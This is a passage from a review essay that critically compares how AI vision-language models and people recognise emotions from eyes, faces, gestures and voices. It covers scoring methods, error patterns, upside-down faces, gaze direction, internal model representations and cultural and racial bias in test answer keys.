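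Eleven open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, had an average kappa of 0.425 when scored on written lists and 0.553 when scored on the probability of "yes". With probability scoring, all eleven agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did.

A second expert is fairly easy to match, because one person's ratings include that person's quirks. Averaging three experts' ratings removes some of these quirks, and the average has an agreement of 0.563 with the fourth expert. The models' mean agreement under the same conditions was 0.543. Only one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, did significantly better than the three-expert average, and six did significantly worse.

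In a test on 500 of the portraits, two sources contributed about equally to the improvement. Agreement between two experts on these portraits was 0.454.

| How the model was asked and read | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| One written list covering all 40 emotions | 0.41 |
| One emotion at a time, with a written rating from 0 to 7 | 0.472 |
| The same question, averaging the ratings by their probabilities | 0.521 |
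| One emotion at a time, using the probability of "yes" | 0.527 |

A yes-or-no question has no special advantage over a rating. On the full set, treating each answer as yes or no gave 0.362, worse than the written lists, because it discards all information about intensity.

The second row is the fairest comparison with people because the experts also gave whole-number ratings, and nobody can directly read the probability that an expert would have given a different rating. In that row, the models were about as good as a second expert, not clearly better.

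### How far the new result goes

Part of the high score depends on the conversion to the experts' scale. Without it, the average rose only from 0.394 to 0.415, and just two models scored significantly above the level of a second expert. The conversion provides information about how often experts give each rating, but not about which portraits show anger. Four of the eleven models also needed the word "Answer:" to beat a second expert.

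The result also holds across all 40 categories, although the five are the easiest to defend because experts barely agree on many of the others. When scored by probability, every model was significantly above the agreement of 0.202 between two experts, while written lists averaged 0.135.

A bigger limitation is that the eleven models Hallmen and colleagues tested do not include GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed originally, so nobody knows how those models would have done with better questions. The portraits are also synthetic, and image generators may produce clearer or more stereotyped expressions than real people do.

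The new method helped much less on real photographs. Hallmen and colleagues used FACES, a set of 2,052 pictures in which 171 people pose anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral expression. Choosing the expression with the highest probability of "yes" raised average accuracy by 3 percentage points over written answers. Six models improved significantly, three showed no clear change, and two got worse, one of them by 6 points. When the researchers removed the neutral faces and left out one model with unreliable written answers, the method lowered average accuracy by about 2 points.

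Each picture in FACES has one correct answer and intensity doesn't count, so FACES doesn't directly test the earlier result. But this format is closer to that of the Eyes Test, so there is little reason to think that reading probabilities would raise Eyes Test scores much.

A low score on an emotion benchmark may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability, and a high score on a forced-choice test may overstate how well the test-taker would recognize emotions without the answer options. It is unknown whether the four options on the Eyes Test help GPT-4o more or less than they help people. Researchers could test this by showing GPT-4o and people the 36 photographs without options, mixing their answers, and having raters who don't know the source judge how close each answer is to the target word. If GPT-4o's 18-point lead disappeared, the lead would reflect an advantage in choosing between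 supplied words.

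## Do models make the same mistakes as people?

A score gives the number of right answers, but not which items were missed or which wrong answers were chosen. Two test-takers who each get 27 of the 36 items right on the Eyes Test may miss the same nine items or have no misses in common. Even when both miss item 32, one may choose *alarmed* and the other *ashamed*. If GPT-4o reads eyes roughly as people do, it should have trouble with the same photographs and choose similar wrong answers.

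*Error consistency* measures how far two test-takers get the same items right and wrong. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, give the formula:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model and a person agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each gets 75 percent of items right, chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far their actual agreement is above or below that level. On a 36-item test, where each would miss nine items, kappa is 1 if they miss the same nine. If they miss entirely different items, they agree on only 18 and kappa is −0.33.

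This measure doesn't account for which wrong answer each test-taker chose. Strachan and colleagues also examined those choices, in the most detailed comparison of errors on the two Eyes Tests.

### Upside-down eyes

People find faces and expressions harder to recognise upside down. Psychologists call this the *inversion effect* and often take it as a sign that people process a face as a whole instead of feature by feature.

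In the study by Strachan and colleagues, turning the pictures upside down hurt GPT-4o's performance much more than people's. On the Eyes Test, inversion divided people's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 1.99 and GPT-4o's by 11.67. A person who gets 71 percent right with upright pictures would fall to about 55 percent, while a model that starts at 89 percent would fall to about 41 percent.

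On the multiracial version, GPT-4o scored below chance, while people stayed above it. GPT-4o did worst on men's faces. Guessing alone should get about a quarter of the items right, so something must have pushed GPT-4o towards wrong answers.

### A map of the wrong answers

To find out what those answers were, Strachan and colleagues built *confusion matrices* for the Multiracial Eyes Test. A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer a test-taker can give. Theirs had 17 rows and 40 columns. In the much smaller, invented example below, two test-takers, A and B, each judge 100 angry and 100 sad faces, with the same four options every time.

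| Test-taker and faces | Answered "angry" | Answered "sad" | Answered "tense" | Answered "bored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry faces | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, sad faces | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| B, angry faces | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B, sad faces | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Both are right 70 percent of the time, but A's errors are spread evenly and B makes the same error again and again.

The *concentration index* measures this difference. Strachan and colleagues ranked the three wrong options from most to least popular and measured how steeply their shares of the errors fall. An index of 0 means that each wrong option gets a third of the errors, as with A. An index of 1 means that the shares are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. B's index would be extremely high because one option gets every error.

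They also calculated how much information the errors carry about the face. When A answers "tense", the face is as likely to be sad as angry, but when B answers "tense", the face must be angry, so B's mistakes still reveal which emotion the face showed. This information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. A's answers carry 0.37 bits per face, and B's carry 1 bit.

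To separate the errors from the correct answers, Strachan and colleagues compared the information in each matrix, *I*, with two versions of the same matrix. One has its errors spread evenly and the other has the most informative errors possible:

information in errors = (*I* − *I* with even errors) / (*I* with the most informative errors − *I* with even errors)

A scores 0 and B scores 1.

GPT-4o's errors were more concentrated than people's and carried more information, whether the faces were upright or upside down.

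Because of who took the test and how it is built, the two measures don't establish Strachan and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o "consistently reads mental-state-related information during error trials".

The 200 runs per orientation came from one model, while the human answers came from hundreds of people. One person who took the test 200 times would also repeat many mistakes. Strachan and colleagues checked whether differences in accuracy explained why GPT-4o's errors were more consistent than people's. They drew 500 samples of 200 people from Kim and colleagues' data, matching each sample to GPT-4o's average score and spread. GPT-4o's errors were still more consistent, but each sample consisted of different people. It would be fairer to compare these samples with many different models, or to compare GPT-4o with a few people who each take the test repeatedly.

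The other difficulty is that the Multiracial Eyes Test uses fixed sets of answer words, each with only one right answer. Suppose a model ignored the pictures and always picked the same wrong word from each set, with a different word for every set. You could tell from its answer which set it had been given, and therefore which word was correct. The model would get the highest possible score for information in errors without using the faces at all.

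That can't fully explain the results for upright faces, because GPT-4o gets most of them right and does far worse when only the picture changes. It could still explain the results for upside-down faces. If GPT-4o couldn't interpret the pictures and defaulted to certain words, its errors would be consistent, and it could score below chance if those words happened to be wrong. Running the test without pictures would show which words GPT-4o chooses by default.

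### "Threatening" and "scared"

Strachan and colleagues also compared the matrices by correlating the cells of one with the cells of another, separately for correct answers and errors. For correct answers, people and GPT-4o were moderately similar in both orientations, so the same target words tended to be easy for both.

People made much the same mistakes with upright and upside-down faces. GPT-4o's mistakes resembled people's when the faces were upright, but with upside-down faces they resembled neither people's mistakes nor its own upright ones. For example, when people misread a threatening face, they tended to call it angry in both orientations. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright threatening faces, but it systematically mistook upside-down ones for scared, which was the error people made least.

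One possible explanation is that GPT-4o reads an upside-down face as if it were upright. In an angry face, the inner ends of the eyebrows point down towards the nose, in a V shape. When the picture is upside down, the V becomes a Λ, which is closer to how people draw a frightened or sad face. This would also help to explain the score below chance, because the model would tend to choose a particular wrong word instead of picking at random. This is only a guess, but researchers could easily test it by telling the model that the picture is upside down, or by showing it faces in which only the eyebrows are flipped.

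### Is the problem faces or rotation?

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o does badly with upside-down faces because it saw few of them in training. They cite research on image-recognition networks, which show an inversion effect after training on upright faces and the opposite effect after training on upside-down ones.

But the same argument applies to chairs, cars and anything else that usually appears upright. According to OpenAI's documentation, which Strachan and colleagues cite, GPT models have trouble with rotated images. Inversion would reveal something about how GPT-4o processes faces only if it lowered performance less on other pictures, and the study didn't test this.

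The closest comparison comes from a study of object recognition by Ollikka and colleagues. They showed 24 people and several models computer-generated images of 51 kinds of object, either upright or rotated in three dimensions, and asked them to choose between two names. People with unlimited time recognised 98.9 percent of the rotated objects, and Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 97.7 percent. The GPT-4 and Claude models did significantly worse with rotated objects than with upright ones.

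This suggests that some of GPT-4o's trouble with upside-down eyes comes from a general difficulty with unusual orientations. The comparison is loose, though, because tipping an object in three dimensions also hides parts of it, which turning a photograph upside down does not. The researchers also chose nearly half of the rotated images for having fooled another neural network.

Models also have trouble with rotated versions of ordinary photographs. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) rotated pictures in steps of 30 degrees and asked questions whose answers don't depend on orientation. Many answers changed anyway.

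The models seem to notice when a picture is upside down. *RotBench* (2025) tested leading models on 350 images and found that they reliably recognised upside-down pictures but confused quarter turns to the left with quarter turns to the right. However, it may be easier to tell that a landscape is upside down than that a narrow strip of face is.

Gemini would be a good model for a control test because rotating objects hardly affects its performance. If its score on upside-down eyes dropped as sharply as GPT-4o's, the cause would more likely be something about faces. GPT-4o's large inversion effect shows that it differs from people, but without that test there is little evidence of why.

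### Gestures and voices

The EU-Emotion materials allow a comparison of models' and people's errors when no faces are shown. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, published in September 2026, tested three Gemini models in February and March 2025 on 36 silent clips of actors filmed from the neck down and 42 recordings of actors speaking meaningless sentences with feeling. Each model judged every clip and recording 20 times, with no memory of earlier answers. The human scores came from the studies that originally tested the materials.

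People recognised 77 percent of the gestures, compared with 71 percent for Gemini Pro 2, 65 for Flash 2 and 60 for Pro 1.5. On voices, people scored only 45 percent. Pro 2 and Flash 2 did about as well, at 47 and 45 percent, and Pro 1.5 scored 36.

The most striking difference was between positive and negative emotions:

| Test-taker | Positive gestures | Negative gestures | Positive voices | Negative voices |
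|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 77% | 45% | 46% |
| Gemini Pro 2 | 85% | 59% | 53% | 44% |
| Gemini Flash 2 | 80% | 51% | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 64% | 53% | 36% | 38% |

The researchers call this a positivity bias and warn that a model used in mental health care might overlook distress. The confusion matrices suggest the problem is less alarming, because the models mostly mistook one negative emotion for another. They labelled sad people disgusted 30 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, and frightened people ashamed 38 to 55 percent of the time. A model that makes these errors still detects that something is wrong but misidentifies it. But Pro 1.5 sometimes labelled hurt people happy.

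The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the published statistics imply. The analysis treats all 720 answers about gestures as independent, but 20 identical answers from a model about the same clip provide little more information than one. There were only 14 positive and 20 negative clips. Counting clips instead of answers, the 27-point gap for Pro 2 has a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Flash 2 shows a similar gap, but it judged the same clips, so an unlucky selection of clips would affect both models.

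The selection may also have reduced the variation in the human results. The researchers used only materials that 40 to 95 percent of people had recognised, which removed the hardest and easiest for people but not the hardest and easiest for models.

The paper proposes that the gap most likely comes from the stage of training in which developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, since people may prefer cheerful and agreeable answers. Its evidence is that the gap was largest in the newer models, which probably had more of this training. But the newer models differ in many other ways too, so testing this explanation would require comparing the same model before and after that stage.

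### Why happy faces are easy

Other studies have also found that models do best on happiness. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open vision-language models, five neural networks trained to recognise expressions, and the commercial program FaceReader. It used two sets of posed photographs and two sets of video clips of actors speaking.

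Nearly every system recognised happiness best. On both sets of photographs, four of the five vision-language models scored zero on fear. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues describe this as a marked bias towards happiness.

But a model can be good at recognising happiness without overusing the word. The scores in this study are F1 scores, which combine the share of happy faces that a model finds with the share of its "happy" answers that are correct. On one set of photographs, all five vision-language models scored 100 for happiness, so they never called any other face happy. On the video clips, their scores ranged from 62 to 91, so they missed some happy people, called others happy, or both. BLIP-2, the weakest model, sometimes gave the same answer, such as "happy", to almost everything.

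Happiness may be easier to identify because it was the only clearly positive option among the seven and a smile is enough to recognize it. People find happy faces easy for the same reason, and the larger models that labeled fearful NimStim faces as surprised also did best on happy ones. A preference for smiles is therefore weak evidence that models and people work differently. This preference also can't fully explain the results for gestures, where no faces were visible and the models had to distinguish several positive emotions.

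The models in this study are much smaller than GPT-4o, and their scores changed with the wording of the prompt. BLIP-2 averaged 11 percent with one prompt and 32 percent with another. These models' failure to recognise fear may not be typical of leading models.

### Common words and rare ones

In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) propose that models do best on the emotions people write about most. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on 45 video clips for each of 11 emotions, and compared the F1 score for each emotion (from 0 to 1) with how often its name appears in English books. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen. Gemini scored 0.60 for happiness and 0.26 for disappointment, while Qwen scored 0.54 for happiness and 0 for helplessness.

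The proposed explanation is that models learn from web captions to connect pictures with words, and those captions contain few examples of rare words. Developers don't publish their training data, so Agarwal and colleagues used books as a stand-in.

With only 11 emotions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. Common emotions may also be easier to see. Happy people often smile, for example, but it is hard to say what a helpless face looks like. Agarwal and colleagues reported no human scores for the same clips, so we can't tell whether people show the same pattern.

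They offer two further pieces of evidence. The first is that the errors ran mostly in one direction. Disappointed people were labelled sad, but sad people were rarely labelled disappointed. They argue that the confusion should go both ways if the two expressions merely looked alike. This isn't quite right, because disappointment is arguably a kind of sadness. A careful person might make the same one-sided errors, since calling a disappointed person sad is only vague, whereas calling a grieving person disappointed is wrong.

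The better evidence comes from giving Qwen extra training on about 1,500 clips with equal numbers of each emotion. Its answers became more evenly spread across the emotions and it got better at recognizing the rare ones, so it had been able to tell at least some of them apart. That supports the idea that uneven training data caused part of the problem, but it doesn't show that word frequency was the reason.

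The answer format probably helps GPT-4o do well on the Eyes Test despite the test's many rare words. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, "sad" was always available as an alternative to "disappointed". On the Eyes Test, a model can choose a common word only if it is one of the four options. Researchers could check whether word frequency still matters there by comparing GPT-4o's accuracy on items with common and rare target words.

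### Shuffled video

Expressions unfold over time, so Agarwal and colleagues also shuffled the frames of each clip to test whether models use their order. Two specialised video networks lost about 16 percent of their F1 score on the same 11 emotions, but the vision-language models' scores barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.376 to 0.363, and Qwen2.5-VL rose slightly from 0.245 to 0.251.

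The models therefore seem to treat a video largely as an unordered set of photographs. They would have trouble distinguishing a smile that fades into a frown from the reverse. Giving two of the models more frames didn't solve this, because accuracy rose up to about five frames per second and then fell.

Nobody tested people on shuffled frames, and they might also do fairly well if one frame shows the expression at its peak. Gemini also matched the specialised networks without using the order of the frames. On a second set of clips with seven emotions, its F1 score was 0.60, while the networks scored 0.56 and 0.57, although the paper claims that even the most sophisticated models struggle to outperform such networks.

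The finding matters more for the MASC, where the meaning of a glance depends on what happened just before it. Shuffling the frames while leaving the soundtrack intact would show whether Gemini 1.5 Pro used the order of the frames.

### Where is the person looking?

The largest gap between models and people is in judging where someone is looking, which seems simpler than reading emotions. In *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used 900 photographs of a person sitting at a table with two to four objects and asked which object the person was looking at. The 65 people tested got 91 percent right. Guessing would get about 42 percent right, and 94 of the 111 models did no better than that. The best models got about half right.

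GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the best models. This was the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o that beat people on both Eyes Tests in the study by Strachan and colleagues, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the model that did well on the MASC. A person who scores 32 out of 36 on the Eyes Test would probably not have trouble telling which of three objects someone is looking at.

People and models also made different errors. When people were wrong, they tended to choose the object next to the right one, as you would expect if they had slightly misjudged the angle. The models' errors were spread almost evenly over the options, though the models chose certain objects, such as a doll, slightly more often.

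The five leading models that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely weren't just guessing. They did worse when there were more objects to choose from, even after allowing for the lower chance of a lucky guess, and four of the five did worse when the objects were closer together. People did worse when the camera was at the side, where the eyes are harder to see, but the models showed no clear drop. Zhang and colleagues' best explanation so far is that the models follow the direction of the head and ignore the eyes, though their sample was too small to rule out that the camera angle also affects some models.

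Another possible explanation is that the eyes were too small in the photographs. Each photograph was 448 by 448 pixels and showed a person, a table and several objects, so the eyes took up very few pixels. In the Eyes Test, the eyes fill the picture. GPT-4o might be able to read eyes close up but not at a distance, which could be tested by repeating the experiment with a magnified view of the face.

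The two results are compatible because Baron-Cohen and colleagues removed items from the Eyes Test that a test-taker could solve from gaze direction alone. A model can therefore do well on the test without being able to follow a gaze.

### What happens inside the model

A model's errors are indirect evidence of how it works. Researchers can also examine the calculations that lead to an open model's answer, and two studies from 2026 did this for emotions in pictures.

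In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three open models of about eight billion parameters each. As a model processes a picture, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many angry faces and subtracted the average over all six emotions in the study. They also removed patterns that occur with neutral pictures, which left an "anger vector". They did the same for the other emotions, and again with written stories instead of faces.

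They then added an emotion vector to the model's calculations as it processed an unrelated face. In Qwen3-VL, this changed the model's answer about the person's emotion in 47 percent of pictures on average, but its answer about the person's gender in only 2 percent. Removing the emotion vectors impaired emotion recognition much more than removing the same number of random directions. The vectors are therefore part of how the model reaches its answer.

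Vectors from stories about anger also made the models classify faces as angry, nearly as well as vectors from the faces themselves did. This is evidence that the models connect faces with something like a general concept of anger that they also use for text. A model could memorise the labels of particular photographs without this connection.

The arrangement of the vectors seems to partly match how people judge emotions. The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, which is also a main dimension in people's ratings of emotions. In most of the picture sets, fear lies close to surprise, and disgust lies close to anger. People often confuse those pairs. But in vectors from one widely used set of face photographs, disgust lies closer to happiness. The choice of pictures changed the arrangement more than the choice of model did, so some of the human-like structure may come from how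 people labelled the pictures.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, traced the steps by which a smaller version of Qwen3-VL processes emotional pictures. They used image-editing software to make neutral copies of the pictures and looked at where the model's calculations for each original and its copy diverged. In the middle layers, components specific to each emotion gather the visual cues. Later layers turn the result into words, using components that work for any emotion. Strengthening these components improved the model's performance on emotion benchmarks, which suggests that they matter for recognizing emotion.

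Both studies make it less likely that such models produce emotion words without using the face. But they cover only a few basic emotions, in models that outsiders can inspect, which excludes GPT-4o. A vector that responds to anger may also represent only that people would call the face angry, not that the person is angry.

The same method could help explain the answers about upside-down faces. Researchers could show an open model an inverted photograph of a threatening face and check its internal calculations before it answers. If they moved towards the fear vector even without answer options, the model would be misreading the face. If they stayed far from every emotion vector but the model still picked "scared" from the list, the answer probably came from a preference for that word.

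## Do the results hold across cultures and ethnic groups?

Whether people call a face angry depends partly on who you ask. Both Eyes Tests use English words, and their answer keys come mainly from people in Britain and the United States. A model that matches those keys might do worse with other faces, other judges or another language.

Studies often treat these possibilities as one. To test whether GPT-4o's score "holds for Koreans", a researcher could show it Korean faces, compare its answers with those of Korean viewers, or translate the four words into Korean. GPT-4o could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

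Most research varies only the race or ethnicity of the face. According to *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions*, studies of emotion across cultures usually define culture by race or ethnicity. But a Korean American actor who grew up in Boston may look Korean and still show emotions the way other Bostonians do.

A test called a "Korean version" might have Korean faces, Korean words or both. Lee, Nam and Hur (2020), in *Development and validation of the Korean version of the Reading the Mind*, gave one such version to 200 adults and found that their scores were stable over four weeks. This stability supports using the test to compare Koreans with each other, but not with Britons.

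### Reading one's own group

People tend to recognise emotions better in members of their own group, which psychologists call the *in-group advantage*. The standard estimate comes from *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002), the meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite, which covers mostly forced-choice experiments. Accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher when the viewer and the person expressing the emotion came from the same national, ethnic or regional group. The advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

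An experiment can show that people recognize emotions better in faces from their own group only if it includes faces and viewers from both groups. If Chinese viewers do worse than Germans on White faces, they may be less familiar with those faces, or they may be worse at the test with any faces.

Schmitt, Sindermann and colleagues (2020) used such a design in *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*. They gave 198 Germans and 223 Chinese people, nearly all students, the 36 original Eyes Test photographs and 36 pictures of Asian eyes. Each group chose among words in its own language, German or Mandarin.

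| Test-takers | White eyes | Asian eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Germans | 69% | 60% |
| Chinese | 60% | 70% |

Schmitt and colleagues found that the German and Chinese groups both averaged 65 percent overall. The Germans scored 9 points higher on the original photographs and the Chinese scored 10 points higher on the Asian ones, so using only one set would have made one group seem better at reading eyes. *Measuring Emotion Perception Ability Using AI-Generated Stimuli* also criticises the original test because its all-White faces can favour White test-takers.

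Familiarity may explain part of the pattern. Chinese participants who had more contact with Western culture scored higher on White eyes, with a correlation of 0.29. The Germans showed no link between contact with Chinese culture and scores on Asian eyes, but few of them had much contact.

The in-group advantage could also come from the answer key. If Asian judges set the key for the Asian pictures, Chinese students might score higher because they agree with those judges about the words, even if they read the eyes no better than the German students do.

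The same-race advantage is less consistent on the Multiracial Eyes Test. Kim and colleagues found that non-White participants did better with non-White faces. Strachan and colleagues tested 400 people and found no same-race advantage for upright faces, though White participants had one when the faces were upside down. All the actors worked in Boston, so American viewers were probably familiar with their expressions whatever the actors' race. The lack of an advantage for upright faces fits the idea that culture matters more than skin colour, but a missing effect in one sample is weak evidence.

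Scores also differ between countries. Quesque and colleagues (2022), in *Does culture shape our understanding of others' thoughts and emotions?*, tested 587 people at 18 sites in 12 countries. After adjusting for age, gender and education, they found that differences between countries accounted for more than 20 percent of the variance in scores, both for recognising emotions and for inferring what others think.

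If 20 percent of the variance lies between countries, a typical country's average is about 0.45 (√0.2) standard deviations above or below the overall average. GPT-4o outscored the online volunteers on the Eyes Test by about 1.3 standard deviations. If scores on that test vary between countries as much as scores on the tests Quesque and colleagues used, comparing GPT-4o with people from a different country would change the size of its lead but rarely remove it.

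A test built in one country may fit people elsewhere less well, so lower scores in some countries don't show that people there are worse at understanding others. To draw that conclusion, psychologists would first need to establish *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test measures the same attribute in the same way in each country.

### How much do the expressions themselves differ?

People with little exposure to Western media provide some of the best evidence that not everyone shows and interprets emotions in the same way. If so, a single answer key may not be correct for every culture.

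Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014, *Perceptions of emotion from facial expressions are not culturally universal*) asked Americans and members of the Himba, an ethnic group in north-western Namibia, to sort photographs of posed expressions into piles by emotion. Without emotion words, the Americans' piles roughly matched the expected emotions, but the Himba's did not. When the researchers supplied the words, both groups moved closer to the expected pattern, but large differences remained. A list of answer options can therefore make two cultures' perceptions of emotion look more alike than they are.

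People from different cultures sometimes read the same face differently. Westerners usually see fear in a gasping face with wide eyes and an open mouth. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) report that people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea tended to see it as angry and threatening. A model that answered "afraid" would be marked wrong on a test whose answer key came from Trobriand votes.

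In *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal* (2012), Jack, Garrod and colleagues looked for cultural differences without starting from Western photographs. They showed each of 15 Western and 15 East Asian viewers 4,800 computer animations of a face making random combinations of movements. Viewers said which of six emotions they saw, if any, and how strong it was. The researchers then worked out which movements each viewer associated with each emotion.

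The Western viewers' associations formed six fairly distinct groups. The East Asian viewers' associations overlapped more, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger, and these viewers relied more on early eye movements to judge intensity. Thirty people is a small sample, and the method measures what viewers expect, which may differ from how faces actually move. The six emotions also came from a Western list, so some of the overlap could be because the categories suited the East Asian viewers less well.

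Studies of much larger collections of images find more consistency across cultures. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) used about 6 million clips from everyday videos in 144 countries and found that 12 world regions shared about 70 percent of the links between expressions and situations such as weddings or sports events.

However, Cowen and colleagues' software was trained on expression labels from English-speaking raters in India. People in each country weren't asked to name the expressions themselves, so the study can't show whether they would give them the same names.

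Srinivasan and Martinez (2018), in *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, asked people in several languages. They translated 821 English emotion words into Spanish, Mandarin, Farsi and Russian, and entered the words into search engines in countries where people speak those languages or English. This produced about 7.2 million images. Software recorded which of 14 facial movements each face showed.

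Fourteen facial movements, each present or absent, can form 16,384 combinations. Srinivasan and Martinez found that only 35 of these appeared at least 100 times in every language group, and another 8 did so in some groups but not all. They also found all 43 in 10,000 hours of online video.

They then showed 50 images of each of the 35 shared expressions to 30 people per language group, who described the emotion in their own words. The most common description was the same in all five groups for 34 of the 35 expressions. That is impressive for free naming, although the researchers merged related words, counting "irritated" as "anger", for example.

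Even when there is agreement on the most common word for an expression, many people may choose a different one. The share who chose the most common word ranged from 22 to 89 percent across the expressions. Speakers of different languages agreed about whether an expression was pleasant, but not about how energetic it was.

The search method probably also made cultures look more similar. A search for "anger" tends to find pictures that someone has labelled as angry, including stock photographs with exaggerated poses. People who post and label pictures online have also seen many faces from other countries.

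The evidence suggests that a test made of broad smiles would work well across cultures and ethnic groups, but one made of subtle looks probably would not. The Eyes Test is much closer to a test of subtle looks.

### GPT-4o and the race of the face

Researchers have mostly tested whether models do equally well on faces of different races. Strachan and colleagues reported in their 2024 preprint that GPT-4o was more accurate on the White faces of the Multiracial Eyes Test than on the non-White ones. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so the non-White items weren't simply harder for everyone.

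The reported comparison combines upright and upside-down faces, and GPT-4o scored below chance on the upside-down ones. So some or all of the gap could come from pictures that GPT-4o couldn't interpret properly anyway.

The test also has only 37 items, and repeating it adds little information about how GPT-4o handles White and non-White faces in general. If the items were split about evenly between the two groups, the gap in accuracy between them would have a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points, given GPT-4o's overall accuracy. A few awkward photographs or unusual words could produce a large gap.

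The abstract of Strachan and colleagues' 2026 journal article no longer mentions race, though the preprint's abstract did. This doesn't mean the finding was wrong, since abstracts have limited space.

Other studies found no disadvantage for non-White faces. eMHIC reports that in the study using NimStim's photographs of whole faces, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude did not vary with the actor's race or sex, but it also lists NimStim's limited ethnic diversity as a weakness.

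A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, from the group that tested Gemini on the MASC, used separate Eyes Tests with White, Black and Korean faces. OwnYourAI reports that GPT-4o scored 83 percent on the White version, 94 percent on the Black version and 86 percent on the Korean one. Those percentages correspond to 30, 34 and 31 of 36 items.

OwnYourAI describes this as "No Bias Detected", which is fair, but the study could easily have missed a moderate bias. Each test has only 36 items, so a difference of about five items could be luck. GPT-4o did worst on the White version, which is the original and by far the most famous. If it had memorised that version and not the newer ones, one would expect it to do best there.

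The vendor's summary contains mistakes, so its figures may be unreliable. It gives the human average as 26.3 percent, which is probably a score of 26.3 out of 36. It also lists ChatGPT-4 at 50 percent on the White version and describes this as close to the human average, although ChatGPT-4 scored 72 and 75 percent in 2023.

There is no convincing evidence that GPT-4o reads upright non-White faces much worse than White ones, but the samples are too small to show that it reads them equally well.

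### Assumptions about who gets angry

A model can be equally accurate on two groups and still make different errors on each. Suppose it gets 80 percent right for both Black and White actors, but mislabels the rest of the Black actors as angry and the rest of the White actors as sad. A school or employer using the model would wrongly see anger much more often in Black people. The confusion matrices that Strachan and colleagues published don't separate faces by race, so they can't show whether this happens.

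*Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) looked for such assumptions in four open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models 2,100 descriptions of events, such as a former friend spreading rumours, and asked what emotion a person would mainly feel. Each prompt described the person in words, for example as "a White Male", showed a photograph of them, or did both. There were 400 photographs, 100 each of Asian, Black, Latin and White people.

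Given only words, the models chose anger about 39 percent more often for Black people than for Asian people. They chose shame most often for Asian people, and guilt more often for White people than for Latin people. Given only photographs, they still chose anger most often for Black people, but the groups differed less. Among Black people, they chose anger more often for those with darker skin.

The effect was smaller with photographs even though the models correctly identified race in 77 percent of them when asked directly. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that the models can infer race from a face but mostly don't use it to predict emotion unless the text mentions it.

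The published significance tests add little. The study produced about 30 million answers from the same 2,100 events and 400 faces, so even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The gap in anger with written labels is large enough to matter without a test, but the skin-tone result needs more support because it is based on only 16 photographs per shade for each sex.

All 400 people had neutral expressions, so the study shows which emotions the models attribute to people who aren't showing any, not how the models interpret expressions. These tendencies could still affect an emotion test when the face is ambiguous. Researchers could check by putting the same slight frown on computer-generated faces of different races and counting how often a model labels each one angry.

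### One answer key for every face

Even perfect equality across races would leave the question of culture open. Imagine a test with 50 White and 50 Asian faces, for which an American panel and a Chinese panel each vote on the answers. Suppose the panels disagree about 5 of the White faces and 15 of the Asian ones. A model that always gave the American panel's answer would get these scores:

| Answer key | White faces | Asian faces |
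|---|---|---|
| American | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese | 90% | 70% |

A researcher who had only the American answer key would report that the model showed no racial bias, even though Chinese viewers would disagree with the model about nearly a third of the Asian faces.

The numbers are invented, but answer keys do differ in practice. Researchers changed some of the answers when they adapted the Eyes Test for Chinese students. On those photographs, a model that follows the British key would be wrong under the Chinese one.

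The multiracial tests can't show differences like these, partly because of how researchers built them. The Multiracial Eyes Test uses American actors, and its items were chosen partly to agree with the original test. Handley, Kubota and colleagues (2019), who work at American universities, present the test with Black faces in *Black "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" task*. They collected ratings in three rounds and, between rounds, removed pictures that didn't match the original test.

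Matching the two versions of the test for difficulty was sensible because the aim was to compare how people read Black and White faces, and a difference in difficulty would have spoiled the comparison. But it makes the Black version deliberately similar to a test with a British answer key. GPT-4o's 94 percent is therefore evidence that it can apply much the same standard to Black faces, but not of how people in Nigeria, for example, would interpret those faces or how well GPT-4o would read Nigerians' faces.

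### A test built in China

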